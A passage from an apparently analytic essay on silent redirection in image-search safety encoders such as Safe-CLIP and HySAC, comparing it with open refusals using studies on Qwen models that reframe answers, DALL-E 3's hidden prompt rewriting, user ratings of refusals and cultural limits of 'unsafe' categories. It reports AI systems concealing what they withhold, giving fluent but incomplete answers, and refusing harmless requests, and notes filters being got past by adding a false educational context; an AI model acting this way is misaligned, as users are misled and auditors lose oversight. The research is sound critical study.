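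Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of reframed answers rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, with a low of 2.0% in the third generation. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so the trend may not come from a change in policy alone. Yang and colleagues don't identify a cause inside the models, and nobody has shown that these models redirect embeddings as Safe-CLIP does. Still, the consequence for users is similar because a fluent answer, unlike a refusal, gives them no sign that they should look elsewhere.

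Auditors also have difficulty detecting reframed answers. A program that looked for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Language models given a list of the facts each answer should contain did better, but still found fewer than half of the cases that at least two of three human experts had flagged. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as reframing. Image search may be easier to audit, because a tester who knows what the collection contains can check whether a given photograph appears in the results.

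Hidden changes can also make a system harder to use. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, making at least ten attempts. One group used DALL-E 2, another used the newer DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without notifying the user.

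In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than DALL-E 2, and about half of the improvement came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Hidden prompt rewriting removed 58% of the improvement. The rewriting was meant to improve picture quality, not safety, and no group could see the rewritten prompts, so the experiment can't separate the harm of rewriting from the harm of concealing it. But people also learn to use a search engine by changing a word and seeing what happens. If the system redirects only some queries, a user whose harmless query was redirected can't tell which word to change.

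A rewrite can also add claims the user never made. Cheng and colleagues found that one common way to get a harmless prompt past a filter was to add a safe context, such as an educational purpose. The user may never have mentioned that purpose, so a log that keeps only the rewritten prompt could misrepresent the request. Operators can avoid this by storing both the original and rewritten prompts.

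### What users prefer to a refusal

Several studies have asked people how they feel about refusals, but they all tested text chatbots. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot replies each. The participants played the part of someone with a harmless or a malicious motive. Each reply followed one of five strategies:

- **Direct refusal**, with no reason.
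- **Explained refusal**, which gave the reason.
- **Redirection**, which openly declined and offered related information on a safer topic.
- **Partial compliance**, which gave vague, general information and never mentioned a refusal.
- **Full compliance.**

People preferred full compliance, whatever their assigned motive. Direct refusal most reduced ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again, while partial compliance reduced them less than half as much. Explained refusal and redirection fell in between, with explained refusal rated slightly higher, especially on transparency.

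When the chatbot in this study used "redirection", it told the user that it was declining, which HySAC and Safe-CLIP do not do. Silent redirection in a search engine is more like partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues describe as creating an illusion of compliance. Their participants preferred partial compliance, which concealed the refusal, and even rated it as more transparent than an open refusal. Transparency ratings evidently measure how open a system seems, which can differ from how open it is.

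In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for refusals due to a lack of knowledge rather than safety concerns. They showed 599 people general-knowledge questions with correct answers, false answers and refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they preferred the false answers to the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An operator who chose a design by user satisfaction alone could easily choose one that misleads people.

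Nahar and colleagues found that explanations made refusals more acceptable when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The same may be true of notices that results have been redirected. If so, users would lose patience with a detector that raises many false alarms. The study also found no evidence that people trusted a system's other answers more because it sometimes refused.

Some research supports redirecting users openly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed elsewhere. For some queries, such as one about suicide methods, pointing the user elsewhere is the whole purpose of the reply. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examined chatbot refusals from the viewpoints of people seeking mental health support and of professionals.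 It treats a refusal as a process that starts with what the user expected and continues after the referral. By that standard, a safe first result doesn't show that the system handled the query well.

These findings may not carry over to picture search, where users expect a list of results and can skip the bad ones. Researchers could test this directly by giving each person silently redirected pictures, redirected pictures with a notice, or a refusal, then asking how satisfied they were and whether they believed the collection contained what they had asked for. Answers to the second question would show how many people silent redirection had misled.

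### Who draws the boundary

A system can notify users when it withholds something, but someone still has to decide what it should withhold. HySAC, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP base that decision on ViSU's twenty categories, which came from the Safe Latent Diffusion researchers. A language model then wrote captions for the categories, so the way it described cruelty or an obscene gesture also became part of the definition of unsafe content.

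Several of the categories depend on where the user lives. Using cannabis is legal for adults in Canada and a serious crime in Singapore, so an international search engine can't use a single definition of "illegal activity". Some gestures are friendly in one country and obscene in another. One operator might count a photograph of a woman breastfeeding as nudity, while another might consider it ordinary family life.

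Poppi and colleagues write that the boundary between safe and unsafe should be inclusive, equitable and free from cultural or ideological bias. This is a good aim, but no boundary can be free from cultural bias, because people in different cultures disagree about where it should be. They also suggest that each organisation should fit the restrictions to its own laws and customs. This is more realistic, but it conflicts with the first aim, because a boundary fitted to one country's customs will reflect that country's biases.

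HySAC puts all twenty unsafe categories on one distance scale, so an operator can move the target in or out but can't adjust a single category. A hospital that wants photographs of wounds but no pornography, or a museum that wants nudes but no gore, would have to add a classifier for each category or retrain the encoder with different labels. In a refusal system built from separate classifiers, the operator could switch one of them off.

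Operators also don't always enforce the policies they publish. In tests of image-editing systems, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found that every platform prohibited unsafe sexual images, yet the systems accepted between 14.8% and 38.1% of them. Given the same neutral instruction, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT refused a sexual image but edited a violent one. The wording of the instruction mattered more than the image. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini's and GPT's acceptance rates for safe and unsafe images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Outsiders could measure this because the systems visibly accept or refuse a request, and silent redirection would have made the audit much harder.

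The language of the query can also shift the boundary. All nine models that Yang and colleagues tested reframed political subjects more often in Chinese (16.0% overall) than in English (5.9%). An operator who checks a policy only in English may therefore not know what users get in other languages.

Safe-CLIP and HySAC can be trained to treat anything as unsafe, because their losses depend only on which examples are labeled unsafe and which safe examples they are paired with. A government could label photographs of a protest as unsafe, pair them with photographs of a parade, and train an encoder that redirects searches for the protest to the parade. An auditor could look for this in HySAC by embedding captions about protests, religious minorities or same-sex couples and checking whether they lie farther from the origin than comparable captions. With Safe-CLIP, the auditor could compare the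 results with those of the original CLIP. Both tests require access to the encoder, so an operator that keeps the weights private to prevent misuse would have to give auditors another way to run it.
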